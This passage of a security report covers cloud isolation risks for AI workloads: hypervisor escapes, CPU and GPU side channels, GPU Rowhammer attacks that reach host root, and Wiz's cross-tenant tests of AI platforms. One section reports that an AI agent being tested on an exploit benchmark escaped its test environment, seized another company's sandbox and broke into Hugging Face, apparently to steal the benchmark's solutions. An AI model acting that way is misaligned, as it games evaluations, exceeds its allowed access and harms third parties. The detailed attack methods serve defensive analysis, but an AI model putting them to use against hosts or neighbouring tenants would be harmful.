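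The fix adds checks at five places in the kernel's networking code to reject checksum instructions that point into the IP header. Michael S. Tsirkin, the Red Hat developer who wrote it, called it "a defence in depth measure" and said that the kernel still needed a fuller check where packets enter. Until Linux has one, other networking code may still accept invalid instructions from a guest.

### What Vercel's challenge showed

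Yibelo found PwnEscape because of the contest that Vercel announced in August 2026. Vercel was responding partly to incidents in which AI agents had bypassed network restrictions without leaving their virtual machines, so it invited attacks on its network controls as well as its microVMs.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, the $1 million was a limit on total payouts. A single report could earn at most $50,000, for a flaw that would let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Yibelo received the maximum, and his was the only report that Vercel rated critical. His team used an AI model to help analyse the kernel's code and found the first sign of the flaw within three days.

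Vercel said no one in the contest showed they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data. This is encouraging, but the contest was short, and researchers had limited reason to share their best methods. Google offers five times as much for a KVM escape, and a criminal or government buyer might offer more.

Yibelo found no mistakes in Vercel's setup and considered it stronger than normal industry practice. But Vercel's microVMs needed a network connection, and the host handled their packets with the same Linux code that many other services use. A provider can remove virtual devices that customers don't use, such as a floppy disk drive, but most customers need the network.

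### Which clouds allow nested virtualization, and do GPU machines?

Turning off nested virtualization stops guests from exploiting four of the five flaws in the table. Whether it is on by default depends on the software and the processor. VirtFusion, which sells software for managing virtual servers, warns that current Linux kernels turn it on for both Intel and AMD processors, so its customers are exposed unless they turn it off. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, an older system, has it off by default.

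Large cloud providers differ in where they enable nested virtualization. Yomtov's attack worked on DigitalOcean, so the company had enabled it on at least some AMD hosts. His team surveyed other clouds and found that many were not vulnerable because they had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD. Kim named Google Cloud and AWS as examples of public clouds that Januscape might threaten, but he did not show that an attack worked on either. Google Cloud and Azure offer nested virtualization on selected types of virtual machine, but the KVM flaws do not apply to Azure's own hypervisor, Hyper-V.

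There is little public evidence about GPU machines, and none of the five disclosures reports a test on one. A provider's general policy may not apply to them, since it can allow nested virtualization on its ordinary machines and block it on those with GPUs, or the reverse. A customer can check whether their own virtual machine has the feature, but would need to ask the provider whether any other guest on the same host can use it. This matters less to a customer who rents every GPU in a server, since other tenants' GPU jobs cannot run there.

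A company that runs code written by AI agents may want to put each agent in its own microVM, which requires nested virtualization if the company rents ordinary virtual machines. The microVMs put a stronger barrier around each agent, but if the provider allows nested virtualization for everyone, a hostile customer also gets a way to attack the host. Vercel avoids this problem by renting bare-metal servers from AWS and running its microVMs directly on them.

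The agents can't necessarily use the same attacks as a hostile customer, because Januscape and Zapscape require root in the outer guest, which the sandbox company controls. An agent inside a microVM would first have to escape into that outer guest, unless the company had also allowed nested virtualization inside the microVM.

The same flaws can matter even on a machine with no hostile virtual machines. Linux programs create virtual machines through a device file called /dev/kvm. Anyone who can open this file may be able to create a guest, attack KVM from inside the guest and become root on the host. Red Hat's systems let every user open it by default. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) reports that Ubuntu restricts it to root and a trusted group, and that ordinary containers cannot start virtual machines with KVM but privileged ones may be able to.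 An operator who gives a container access to /dev/kvm so that it can run microVMs therefore also exposes KVM's flaws to that container.

Arnold warns that disabling nested virtualization can interrupt legitimate work, and VirtFusion's instructions require a host reboot. Disabling it also does not protect against PwnEscape, so a provider that has done so still has to update its hosts.

### Xen: the same outcome without nested virtualization

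Like KVM, the open-source hypervisor Xen has had recent flaws. Amazon built its early cloud on Xen, and some providers still use it. On 3 November 2026, Xen's developers disclosed two flaws, CVE-2026-102703 and CVE-2026-102704, that let a guest read and write the memory of any other virtual machine, including Dom0, the privileged one that manages the host. The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026) reports that patches are available.

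Both flaws are in Xen's grant copy feature, which lets one virtual machine copy data to or from another with permission. Duggan (2026) explains in *A Xen Flaw Found by Anthropic's Claude Lets One Guest VM Read* that Xen saves time by reusing the results of earlier permission checks when it makes several copies in a row, but it sometimes reused a result that did not apply to the next copy. In one flaw, Xen confuses a memory page's number with a permission's number. In the other, a check is in the wrong place, so a guest can directly specify another guest's memory when it should be able to specify only its own.

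The flaws affect every version since Xen 4.6, and the developers know of no workaround. Duggan found no reports of real attacks and no published exploit, so there is less evidence than for CVE-2026-99312 that someone could use these flaws on a live cloud. Xen's developers are nonetheless clear about the possible damage. Another flaw in the grant-copy code had already been reported in July, which the Xen Project's *grant-table* (2026) describes as a confusion between types of data.

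### VMware ESXi and Hyper-V

Many companies use VMware's ESXi hypervisor in their own data centres, and attackers have exploited it in real break-ins. Results from recent hacking contests are mixed, but at Pwn2Own Berlin in 2025, Nguyen Hoang Thach of the security company STAR Labs exploited ESXi through an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it.

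*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that ESXi was a target again that year, but Giuseppe Calì of the Summoning Team could not get an exploit working in the time allowed. This is only weak evidence that ESXi has become harder to attack. An exploit can fail on stage because it is unreliable or because the test machine differs slightly from the researcher's. The flaw behind it may still be real, and a criminal would not face the contest's time limit.

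Outsiders can read the source code of KVM and Xen, but VMware and Microsoft do not publish the code of ESXi and Hyper-V. This makes it harder for researchers to find flaws in those two and to judge how many remain. The number of published escapes therefore can't show which hypervisor is safest. KVM's long list of published escapes in 2026 partly reflects its popularity, Google's rewards and the ease of studying its code.

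Of the four, Hyper-V has the least public evidence about escapes, although it separates customers on one of the world's largest clouds. No one appears to have published a series of working Hyper-V escapes in 2026 comparable to the Linux ones. Microsoft offers up to $250,000 for serious Hyper-V flaws, the same as Google's top reward for KVM, so low rewards alone don't explain the difference. But Microsoft can fix a flaw on its own servers after a private report, and the researcher may never publish a working attack.

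## Can hardware leaks and faults cross the boundary between tenants?

The escapes described so far depended on mistakes in software. Tenants on one server also share its processors and memory chips, and this hardware can expose data even if the software works as intended. A tenant might read data that an earlier job left in GPU memory, infer secrets from the timing of a shared processor, or use Rowhammer to flip bits in another tenant's memory.

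### Data left behind in GPU memory

Operating systems clear ordinary memory before giving it to another program, but GPUs have not always done the same. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) reported that some GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD did not clear their local memory, a small, fast area where programs keep intermediate results. The next program to use the GPU could read what the last one had left there.

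Researchers tested a GPU for leaks by running one program that wrote a recognisable value into local memory and another that looked for it. They then replaced the first program with a language model and recovered enough leftover data to reconstruct the model's responses. The demonstration exposed a user's chat but not the model's weights.

Sorensen and Khlaaf cite earlier academic studies that found similar leaks between programs on NVIDIA GPUs, including in virtualised systems.

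The remedy is to clear the memory before another program can use it, which usually requires changing the GPU's driver or firmware. Some evidence suggests that NVIDIA's software now does this for a GPU's main memory, which is much larger than local memory and holds the weights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out, during which NVIDIA's software overwrote memory with zeros after a program released it.

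That observation was made on one model of GPU and may not hold for local memory or other makers' chips. A provider can check its own machines by running the two-program test between jobs.

Clearing also works only after the program has finished with the data, so it does not protect the weights of a model that is still running.

### How a processor can leak memory it never hands over

In speculative execution, a modern processor predicts which instructions come next, starts running them early and discards the results if the prediction was wrong.

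Work that the processor does on a wrong guess and then discards can leave traces in its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. An attacker can time memory accesses to work out what the cache holds, and from that infer data their code had no permission to read. In the Spectre attacks, known since January 2018, the attacker also influences the guesses. For example, a guest might cause the hypervisor to run part of its own code speculatively with the wrong data, which leaves a trace of a secret in the cache.

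Processor makers and software developers have added many defences since then. But VUSec, a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, says that on older processors these defences often block particular attacks without removing the underlying flaw. Two attacks from 2025 exploited gaps in these defences.

### VMScape: 32 bytes per second

VMScape, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, let a guest read the memory of QEMU, the host program that emulates the guest's hardware. Existing defences stopped a guest from influencing the processor's branch predictions in the host's kernel but did not fully cover ordinary host programs such as QEMU.

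The researchers demonstrated the attack on a KVM host with an AMD Zen 4 processor. The attack leaked 32 bytes per second and exposed disk encryption keys, according to the paper's abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack can affect all AMD Zen processors and some older Intel ones.

At that speed, an attacker who knew where to look could read a 256-bit key in about a second. Reading one gigabyte would take about a year, and reading the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take almost 2,000 years. The attack therefore directly threatens keys and access tokens, but not weights. Hosts also normally run a separate QEMU process for each virtual machine, so reading one process's memory does not expose every neighbour's memory.

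The Linux fix clears the processor's stored predictions before the host switches from a guest to QEMU. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) said existing defences could deal with the problem on Intel processors and that Intel engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them.

### L1TF Reloaded: a web server's key on Google Cloud

VUSec's attack, L1TF Reloaded, combined two weaknesses that the industry had known about for more than seven years. One of them, L1TF, is a flaw in how older Intel processors handle page table entries marked as not in use. The mark should stop any access through the entry, but during speculative execution the affected processors ignored it and fetched the data anyway if it was already in the L1 cache, the fastest one. A guest could use this to bypass the second page table that normally confines it.

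Cloud providers had responded to L1TF by trying to keep other tenants' data out of the L1 cache while a guest could exploit the flaw. VUSec got past this defense with what it calls "Half-Spectre" code in the hypervisor, which can speculatively load data from the wrong place but has no second step to reveal it. Developers had left a lot of this code in place because it seemed harmless. VUSec used it to bring other tenants' data into the cache, where a guest could read it by exploiting L1TF.

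On Google Cloud, the attack revealed which other virtual machines were on the host, which programs they were running, and the private key of a web server in one of them. With that key, an attacker could impersonate the website. *Rain* (2026), the paper on the attack, reports that the full attack took 15 hours on average, on a busy machine and without detailed knowledge of the host or the victim.

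This is stronger evidence of a danger to cloud tenants than VMScape, because VUSec ran the whole attack on a commercial service. The victims were not real customers, however, as CyberScoop reports that the researchers avoided harming anyone by using hosts reserved for them. It also reports that on AWS they could obtain only non-sensitive host data, so the same processor flaw had very different results at two providers.

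Google paid more than $150,000 for the report, the largest reward in its cloud programme's history. Both companies have updated their hypervisors, according to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025).

L1TF affects Intel processor designs that are older than most current data-centre GPUs, so a server with recent GPUs is unlikely to be vulnerable to it. VMScape is more relevant to those servers because it affects AMD's Zen 4, which came out in the same year as NVIDIA's H100. Both attacks expose the server's ordinary memory, not the GPU's.

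### AMD's Safe RET warning

Safe RET is a Linux defence against attacks that manipulate the processor's prediction of where a function will return. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (6 August 2026) describes a report by Daniël Trujillo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that this defence can fail, allowing information to leak. Trujillo demonstrated this on AMD's Zen 1 and Zen 2 processors and suggested that Zen 3 and Zen 4 might also be affected.

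AMD believes the problem lies in how Linux implements the defence. If so, a kernel update would be enough to fix it, but each provider would have to install the update on its hosts. No one appears to have used the flaw to read another customer's data on a cloud service.

### Side channels inside a GPU, including under MIG

Programs that share a GPU can also learn about each other from its timing. *Leaky DNN*, a 2020 study, recovered secrets about an AI model from the way a GPU switched between two programs taking turns on it.

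MIG's hardware partitions should reduce this problem, but the separation is incomplete. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhenkai Zhang and colleagues found that all MIG instances on a GPU shared its last-level cache of address translations. Two programs in different instances could use this cache to pass messages to each other.

That is a covert channel, so both programs have to cooperate. An intruder who has broken into a victim's instance could use it to smuggle out data, but it does not let a tenant read an unwilling neighbour's memory. The shared memory counters that Nazaraliyev and colleagues found on the GH200 also leak some information between instances. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated using a side channel to copy weights or keys from one MIG instance to another.

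### Rowhammer reaches the GPU

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to refresh every row regularly. In GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, the hardware does this every 32 milliseconds. If a program accesses one row many times, the rows beside it lose charge faster, and a bit can flip before the next refresh.

Manufacturers have built in a defence that detects heavily used memory rows and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, so an attacker can overwhelm it by accessing many others at the same time.

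*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) flipped bits in an NVIDIA GPU's own memory, about a decade after researchers first did so in ordinary computer memory. The attack produced eight flips across four sections of an RTX A6000's memory, and the paper used flips of this kind to reduce the accuracy of AI models. An attacker could have used the method to sabotage another tenant's model, but not to read it.

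NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can repair small errors. Many operators of these cards leave it off because it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### How one flipped bit opens the rest of the memory

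In April 2026, three research teams disclosed much more serious attacks, called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. All three flip a bit in the GPU's page tables.

Like a CPU, a GPU uses page tables to map addresses to pages of memory. The driver gives each program its own tables and stores them in the GPU's memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. Each entry contains the number of the page that an address maps to, so if one bit of that number flips, the address maps to a different page.

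This becomes dangerous if the new page holds another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker's program can then edit that table like ordinary data and map its own addresses to any page in the GPU's memory. The GPU's checks on each access don't prevent this, because they rely on the tables that the attacker now controls.

NVIDIA's driver normally keeps page tables away from programs' data, which should prevent a program from accessing the memory rows next to the tables. However, the driver starts to mix the two when the usual area for page tables fills up, and an attacker can fill that area deliberately. Lin and colleagues suggest changing the driver to keep page tables and data apart permanently.

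A page-table entry also specifies whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. An attacker who can edit entries can therefore direct the GPU to the host's memory. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can read and change all of that memory, including the record of which user a process belongs to. GDDRHammer and GeForge both took over the host this way.

Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, also tested how common the weakness is. They produced bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, so the first successful attack did not depend on an unusually vulnerable card. The rate ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. They produced no flips on eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards. Once they had found a suitable bit, they gained access to the host's memory in about 63 seconds on average.

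*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. They found 1,171 bit flips on it and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware. Their attack changes the page tables one level higher, where a single entry points to a whole table of translations.

### GPUBreach: host root despite the IOMMU

GPUBreach gave an attacker root on the host even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is meant to contain a compromised GPU by limiting it to the parts of the host's memory that the driver has set aside for it.

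The driver and the GPU exchange messages through memory that both can access. Normally only trusted GPU components write the GPU's messages, so the driver accepted some values in them without checking. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can write these messages too. Lin and colleagues falsified a message's length, which caused the driver to copy more data than it had room for and overwrite kernel memory. They used this to gain root access.

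The IOMMU worked correctly throughout. The GPU touched only memory it was allowed to use, and the driver then did the damage by acting on data from the GPU. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver trusted such data, and they recommend that it treat all of it as hostile.

This driver weakness does not depend on the GPU model. Researchers confirmed it on a laptop GPU and on an L4, a server card, by simulating the bit flips, which they could not produce on those cards. It also affected driver versions up to 580.95.05, one of the releases that fixed the flaw behind CUDA de Grâce, so operators who had installed that update were still exposed.

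The attack required ECC to be off, and the attacker needed another side channel to learn where certain data was in the kernel's memory. The attacker also had to find usable bits on the particular card, which took about three hours for each one. Of the 34 flips that Lin and colleagues produced on their A6000, nine were in suitable positions. Once they had found usable bits, they gained control of the GPU's memory in less than 20 seconds.

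They then showed what this control could do to a neighbour on the same GPU:

- **Weights.** They copied the memory of a program serving a language model with about 7 billion weights in roughly a minute and a half. That is more than five million times as fast as VMScape. They used the copies to identify which family each model belonged to and did not try to run them, but the regular layout that Jain and colleagues describe suggests that an attacker could reconstruct a model from such a copy.
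- **Keys.** They recovered an encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although it was in GPU memory for less than a millisecond each time.
- **Code.** By changing one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, they reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The models kept running at nearly normal speed, so a victim who checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

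Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about the attack in November 2025, and then told Google, AWS and Microsoft. Google paid them $600, far less than it paid for L1TF Reloaded, which had worked on Google's cloud.

### GPUThor: error correction slows the attack but does not stop it

ECC would have blocked all the attacks described so far, because they rarely flipped two bits close together. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame this limitation by concentrating accesses on the rows next to the target, whereas earlier GPU attacks had spent just as much effort on decoys. It flipped bits on all four of the GPU models it studied most closely, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000.

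The table compares the five attacks and includes A6000 flip rates, which Lin and colleagues compiled from each team's paper. The rates come from different individual cards, which explains part of the variation.

| Attack | GPUs with flips | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Most serious result | Does the IOMMU stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Damage to a model's accuracy | It does not apply |
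| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Root on the host | No |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Control of all host memory | Yes |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | Root on the host | Yes |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Root on the host with ECC on | Only in some cases |

With so many flips, some fall close enough together that error correction fails. The GPU stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to repair one wrong bit or detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error, in which case the GPU changes a correct bit and continues running.

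Lin and colleagues enabled ECC on an A6000 and attacked four sections of its memory. They caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one three-bit error that it misidentified as repairable. Either type can give an attacker root on the host. The attack using the three-bit error worked even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU kept running normally.

The GPU stops every program about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error. Until then, a program can still use the corrupted page table. That was enough time for Lin and colleagues to take over a host with the IOMMU off, which they say is a common default on Ubuntu.

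ECC still makes the attack much harder. On an A6000, GPUThor took about a minute with ECC off, including the search for usable bits, but the search alone took four days with ECC on. A customer who rents a GPU for a week would have enough time for that, but one whose jobs move to a different GPU every few hours probably would not. Lin and colleagues assumed that no other tenant was using the machine, which makes the layout of GPU memory easier to predict.

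An attacker who only wants to disrupt service needs less preparation. The A6000 with ECC on crashed about once an hour under attack, and each crash stopped every program on the GPU. If recovery took 18 minutes, as it has on average in a large cluster, the machine would be out of service for more than a fifth of the day.

An operator can watch for an unusual number of corrected errors, which may indicate hammering. But the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so a slow increase late in an attack proves little. Stronger error correction or better tracking of heavily used memory rows would address the cause, but both require new hardware.

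Lin and colleagues informed NVIDIA and the large cloud companies in April 2026, and NVIDIA published updated guidance in August, according to CyberInsider. The researchers had rented three of the models they tested, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn on ECC.

### What is known about data-centre GPUs

Most of the largest models run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked next to the processor. No one has publicly demonstrated Rowhammer bit flips in the HBM of an NVIDIA GPU.

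There is little direct evidence. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on the A30, which has HBM2, an older type of HBM, and on several server cards without HBM, including the A10, L4 and L40. They produced no bit flips on any of them. They could not tell whether these GPUs resist Rowhammer or have a built-in defence that would take a different access pattern to defeat. GDDR6 also seemed highly resistant when GPUHammer produced only eight flips, but the count rose several thousandfold within about a year.

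*GPU Memory Exploits*, by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, says the attacks do not currently work on the A100 and H100. The teams think error correction inside the memory chips probably hides single-bit flips. They warn that a future attack might flip several bits at once, as researchers have already done in ordinary server memory with ECC.

According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect several generations of GPUs, including Hopper (the H100's generation) and the newer Blackwell.

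From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can also confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, so a tenant could not easily crash its neighbours by causing one. Confinement would not help against a three-bit error that the GPU fails to detect.

So far, the risk has been demonstrated mainly on workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. Smaller providers rent these cards out for running modest-sized models, but a company with a very large model is unlikely to keep it on them.

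### Does another way of dividing the GPU remove the danger?

Under time-slicing, programs take turns on a GPU but keep their data and page tables in the same memory. The GPUBreach attack worked in this arrangement, and Lin and colleagues say it also works when programs share the GPU through MPS.

MIG might help against these attacks, but nobody has published a test. Each instance has its own part of the memory, so a tenant should not be able to hammer rows next to a neighbour's data. The attacks above do not need to do that, because they corrupt the attacker's own page table. It is unclear whether the hardware would then reject an address in another instance's memory. Lin and colleagues list the effects of MIG and confidential computing on their attack as unknown.

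GPUBreach relies on unified virtual memory, a feature that moves data automatically between the GPU and the host. NVIDIA disables this feature when several virtual GPUs (vGPUs) take turns on one card. GDDRHammer manipulates page tables by a different method, so disabling unified virtual memory may not stop every attack of this type.

Giving each tenant a whole GPU keeps other tenants' weights out of the memory that a malicious tenant can attack. The host may still be exposed, because an attack like GPUBreach goes through the GPU driver. As with ordinary driver flaws, the attacker gains root on the host if the container runs directly on it. If the provider passes the GPU through to a virtual machine, the attacker gains root only in the guest, and the host's IOMMU still limits the GPU to that guest's memory.

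None of these choices prevents leaks like VMScape and L1TF Reloaded, because virtual machines with separate GPUs can still run on the same CPU.

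## What have intruders and researchers reached on shared AI services?

In work published in 2024 and 2025, researchers at Wiz tested live AI services at Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP AI Core and DigitalOcean, starting with ordinary customer accounts. On each service, they reached systems or credentials that could expose other customers, usually without escaping to the host. Real intruders have used hypervisor escapes. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems.

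### How an ordinary customer gets a foothold

AI services run customers' code as part of the product, so an attacker may not need to exploit a flaw to run their own. Hugging Face, a site where people share and run AI models, lets any user upload one. Wiz uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2, a small language model, in a Python file format called Pickle. Pickle files can contain instructions as well as data, so Wiz's code ran when Hugging Face loaded the model. Hugging Face scanned such files and labelled the ones it considered dangerous, but still ran them because many users relied on the format.

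Replicate accepts complete container images, SAP AI Core lets customers define their own training jobs, and DigitalOcean's Paperspace ran containers that customers supplied. Wiz could run code as a normal customer on all four services, but the services differed in what that code could reach next.

| Service | What exposed other customers | What an attacker could reach | Did it take an escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
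| Hugging Face, running models | Cloud credentials that a pod could request | Cluster secrets, which could lead to private models | No |
| Hugging Face, building apps | A registry of container images that many customers shared | Customers' images, to read or replace | No |
| Replicate, first test | A shared queue of requests | Prompts and outputs | No |
| Replicate, second test | The password to a shared queue, found on the host | Prompts and outputs | Yes |
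| SAP AI Core | Internal services that required no password | Training data, code, models and cloud credentials | No |
| DigitalOcean Paperspace | Kubernetes credentials found on the host | Models, secrets and source code | Yes |

### Shared credentials, registries and queues

Wiz's model at Hugging Face ran in a pod on Amazon's EKS. AWS gives each virtual machine, or node, a metadata service from which programs can request credentials for the node's cloud identity. Pods should not normally be able to use that identity, but Hugging Face had kept a common default that let them reach the metadata service. Wiz used the node's identity to list the cluster's pods and read some of its secrets. Wiz recommended a setting that stops pods from reaching the metadata service.

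Wiz calls this a container escape, but the decisive weakness was the credential, and Wiz did not exploit a flaw in the kernel or the container runtime. It is unclear how far Wiz got. In its detailed account, Wiz writes that the secrets could have led to other customers' models, but in its database of cloud incidents, it writes that it did access other customers' models, apps and datasets. The detailed account is probably more reliable, because it describes each step and ends with the secrets.

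Wiz found a second weakness in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting AI apps. Customers supply a Dockerfile, and Hugging Face builds an image from it. The finished app ran in a well-isolated environment, but the build process could connect to an internal registry that stored other customers' images. Wiz found it could read and overwrite all of them. An attacker could have planted code in another customer's app without sharing a server with it. Wiz recommended requiring authentication even for internal registries.

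The shared component at Replicate was a queue of customers' requests in a Redis database. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers' container had no special access to the node and no Kubernetes credentials, but it shared a network connection with a neighbouring container that was already logged in to the queue. The connection was unencrypted, and Wiz's container had enough network privileges to insert its own commands.

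Each item in the queue contained a customer's prompt and the address where Replicate should send updates. Wiz changed that address for a request from another of its own accounts. It then received the prompt and the model's output, and showed that it could alter the output. An attacker could also have sent questions to other customers' private models without paying, but this would not have let them copy the models' weights. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate promptly fixed it.

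SAP AI Core restricted each job more tightly, refusing to run customers' containers as root and sending their traffic through a proxy that blocked access to the internal network. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes two settings that SAP had not blocked. One let a job see the proxy's processes and obtain its access token, and the other let a job run as the proxy's user, which was exempt from the network rules.

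Many services on the internal network were open to anyone who could connect. Six file stores, which held customers' code and training data in a folder for each customer, required no password. The logging system revealed keys to its own storage. A service for installing software on the cluster accepted commands without authentication, and Wiz used it to gain administrator access to the cluster. That access would have let Wiz read other customers' models and the keys they had given SAP for their accounts on AWS and other clouds. Wiz confirmed this by retrieving the keys from its own account in readable form.

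SAP fixed the first problem and replaced the exposed secrets in February 2024, but Wiz found two ways around the fix within two weeks. SAP finished the repairs in May. Wiz argued that requiring passwords on the internal services could have turned a complete takeover into a minor incident. Running each job in its own virtual machine would not have helped much if the job's code could still reach those services.

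### When Wiz did need an escape

Wiz later tested more providers with the first Container Toolkit flaw, CVE-2024-0132. Ben-Sasson and Riancho used it to compromise more than ten providers, and Wiz reported that all the major AI platforms it tested were vulnerable. The consequences depended on what each provider had left on the host.

At DigitalOcean, the host's disk contained Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 nodes. Ben-Sasson and Riancho found that the credentials could give access to other customers' models, secrets and source code. In their published example, they retrieved a secret belonging to their own test container. Updating the toolkit closed that escape, but credentials this powerful would be just as useful to someone who found another escape.

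The same flaw gave them access to a host at Replicate, where they found the password to a central Redis queue. The password again exposed customers' prompts and outputs and would have let an attacker interfere with them. Replicate had fixed the weakness that Wiz reported in January, but customers still shared a queue, so reaching it by another route had much the same effect.

On Azure, the escape did not lead to other tenants. Ben-Sasson and Riancho say that in one of the three cases, their attempts to move through the provider's systems alerted its security team. A summary of their talk identifies that provider as Replicate.

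These tests are good evidence that an attacker could have reached customers' data on commercial services. Wiz ran them to demonstrate access and reported what it found, so they don't show that anyone stole data. Wiz says no customer data was compromised at Replicate or SAP.

### An AI agent inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the solutions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

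The agent first got out of its test environment through an unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages. It then took over a sandbox on another company's infrastructure and used it as a base. Neither step required it to escape from a virtual machine to the host.

The agent first got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. One flaw in the company's processing software exposed files on the worker, including secrets, and another let a dataset run code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent then gained access to the node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and entered several internal clusters. The disclosure does not explain how the agent got from the worker to the node, so it is unclear whether this was a container escape.

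The intrusion resembled Wiz's earlier findings at Hugging Face. Code that processed a customer's upload could reach credentials for a much larger system, and the agent used them to get into that system. But it took far less than it could have. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the benchmark, though it also read some operational records of customers' searches. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models or software packages.

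Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules for what can run on its clusters.

### Escapes from VMware ESXi in real break-ins

The clearest public evidence of attackers using a hypervisor escape comes from VMware's ESXi. On 4 March 2025, VMware fixed three flaws that attackers were already exploiting. GCVE's *CVE-2025-22225* (2025) reproduces a US government entry from the same day, which confirmed that attackers had exploited one of the flaws and set a deadline of 25 March to deal with it.

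ESXi runs a process called VMX for each virtual machine. VMX handles some devices and features such as file sharing, much as QEMU does on a KVM host. An attacker with administrator rights in a guest could combine the three flaws:

- **CVE-2025-22226** (CVSS 7.1) let the guest read parts of VMX's memory that it should not have been able to see.
- **CVE-2025-22224** (9.3) was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, like several in NVIDIA's toolkit. It let the guest write outside the permitted area of memory and run code in VMX.
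- **CVE-2025-22225** (8.2) let code in VMX break out of the restrictions around that process and into the ESXi kernel.

*The Great VM Escape*, by the security monitoring company Huntress, describes a December 2025 intrusion that probably used all three. The attackers appear to have entered the victim's network through a VPN and taken over an administrator's account. They then used tools designed to escape to the host and install a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an attacker return. The tools supported 155 builds of ESXi. Huntress stopped the intrusion and thought it might have ended in ransomware.

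Another attack followed in February 2026, almost a year after the fix. IMDA's *Espionage campaign delivers VSOCKpuppet malware to Telco in Southeast Asia* (2026), a Singapore government advisory, relays findings by the security company CrowdStrike. Spies broke into a telecom company's web server, which ran in a virtual machine, and escaped to the ESXi host, probably through the same three flaws. They installed the same backdoor that Huntress had found, which gave them lasting control of the host and let them copy files from it.

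Neither victim was an AI service, but the attacks matter to companies that run models on their own ESXi servers, because an intruder who enters through one virtual machine could reach the others on its host. They also show that attackers have built escape tools for many versions of the software and kept them ready to use.

None of these intrusions is known to have led to the theft of model weights, and NHN Cloud has not reported such a theft after its 2026 breach. There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing weights through an escape.

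### Why the absence of reported thefts proves little

Many security tools run inside a virtual machine or monitor the network, so they may not detect an attacker who has escaped to the layer underneath. For example, guests communicate with the backdoor on ESXi through a direct channel to the hypervisor. Huntress points out that this traffic never crosses the ordinary network, so firewalls cannot detect it.

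An operator can look for the backdoor by inspecting the host, but ESXi's list of open connections gives only a process number and a vague description. The attackers' tools also restored the settings they had changed, which left less evidence. An intruder who only reads memory may leave even less, because copying weights does not alter them.

A customer who rents part of a server cannot inspect the host or its logs, and so may depend on someone else to notice an intrusion. The provider can inspect them, but may not know which customers' data an intruder read, or may choose not to publish the details. According to SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* (2026), VMware's owner, Broadcom, confirmed the attacks on ESXi without sharing details.

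One of the attackers' programs contained a folder name dated 2 November 2023, within a project named after a virtual machine escape. VMware disclosed the flaws 16 months later. The date suggests that someone was already building tools for an escape, but it does not prove that a working exploit existed by then, because this program only communicates with the backdoor.

Defenders have still detected some attacks. Hugging Face noticed the AI agent when an automated system connected several warning signs, and a provider's security team noticed Wiz's movements after an escape. Both attackers had gone beyond their first machine, which gave defenders more chances to catch them. The lack of public cases is therefore better evidence against frequent takeovers of whole services than against quiet theft from one host.

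Detecting an intrusion also does not guarantee that a company can find out everything the intruder did. Hugging Face reconstructed the agent's actions partly from logs the agent had left on the sandbox it used as a base, and would have known less without them.

### From control of a host to a usable model

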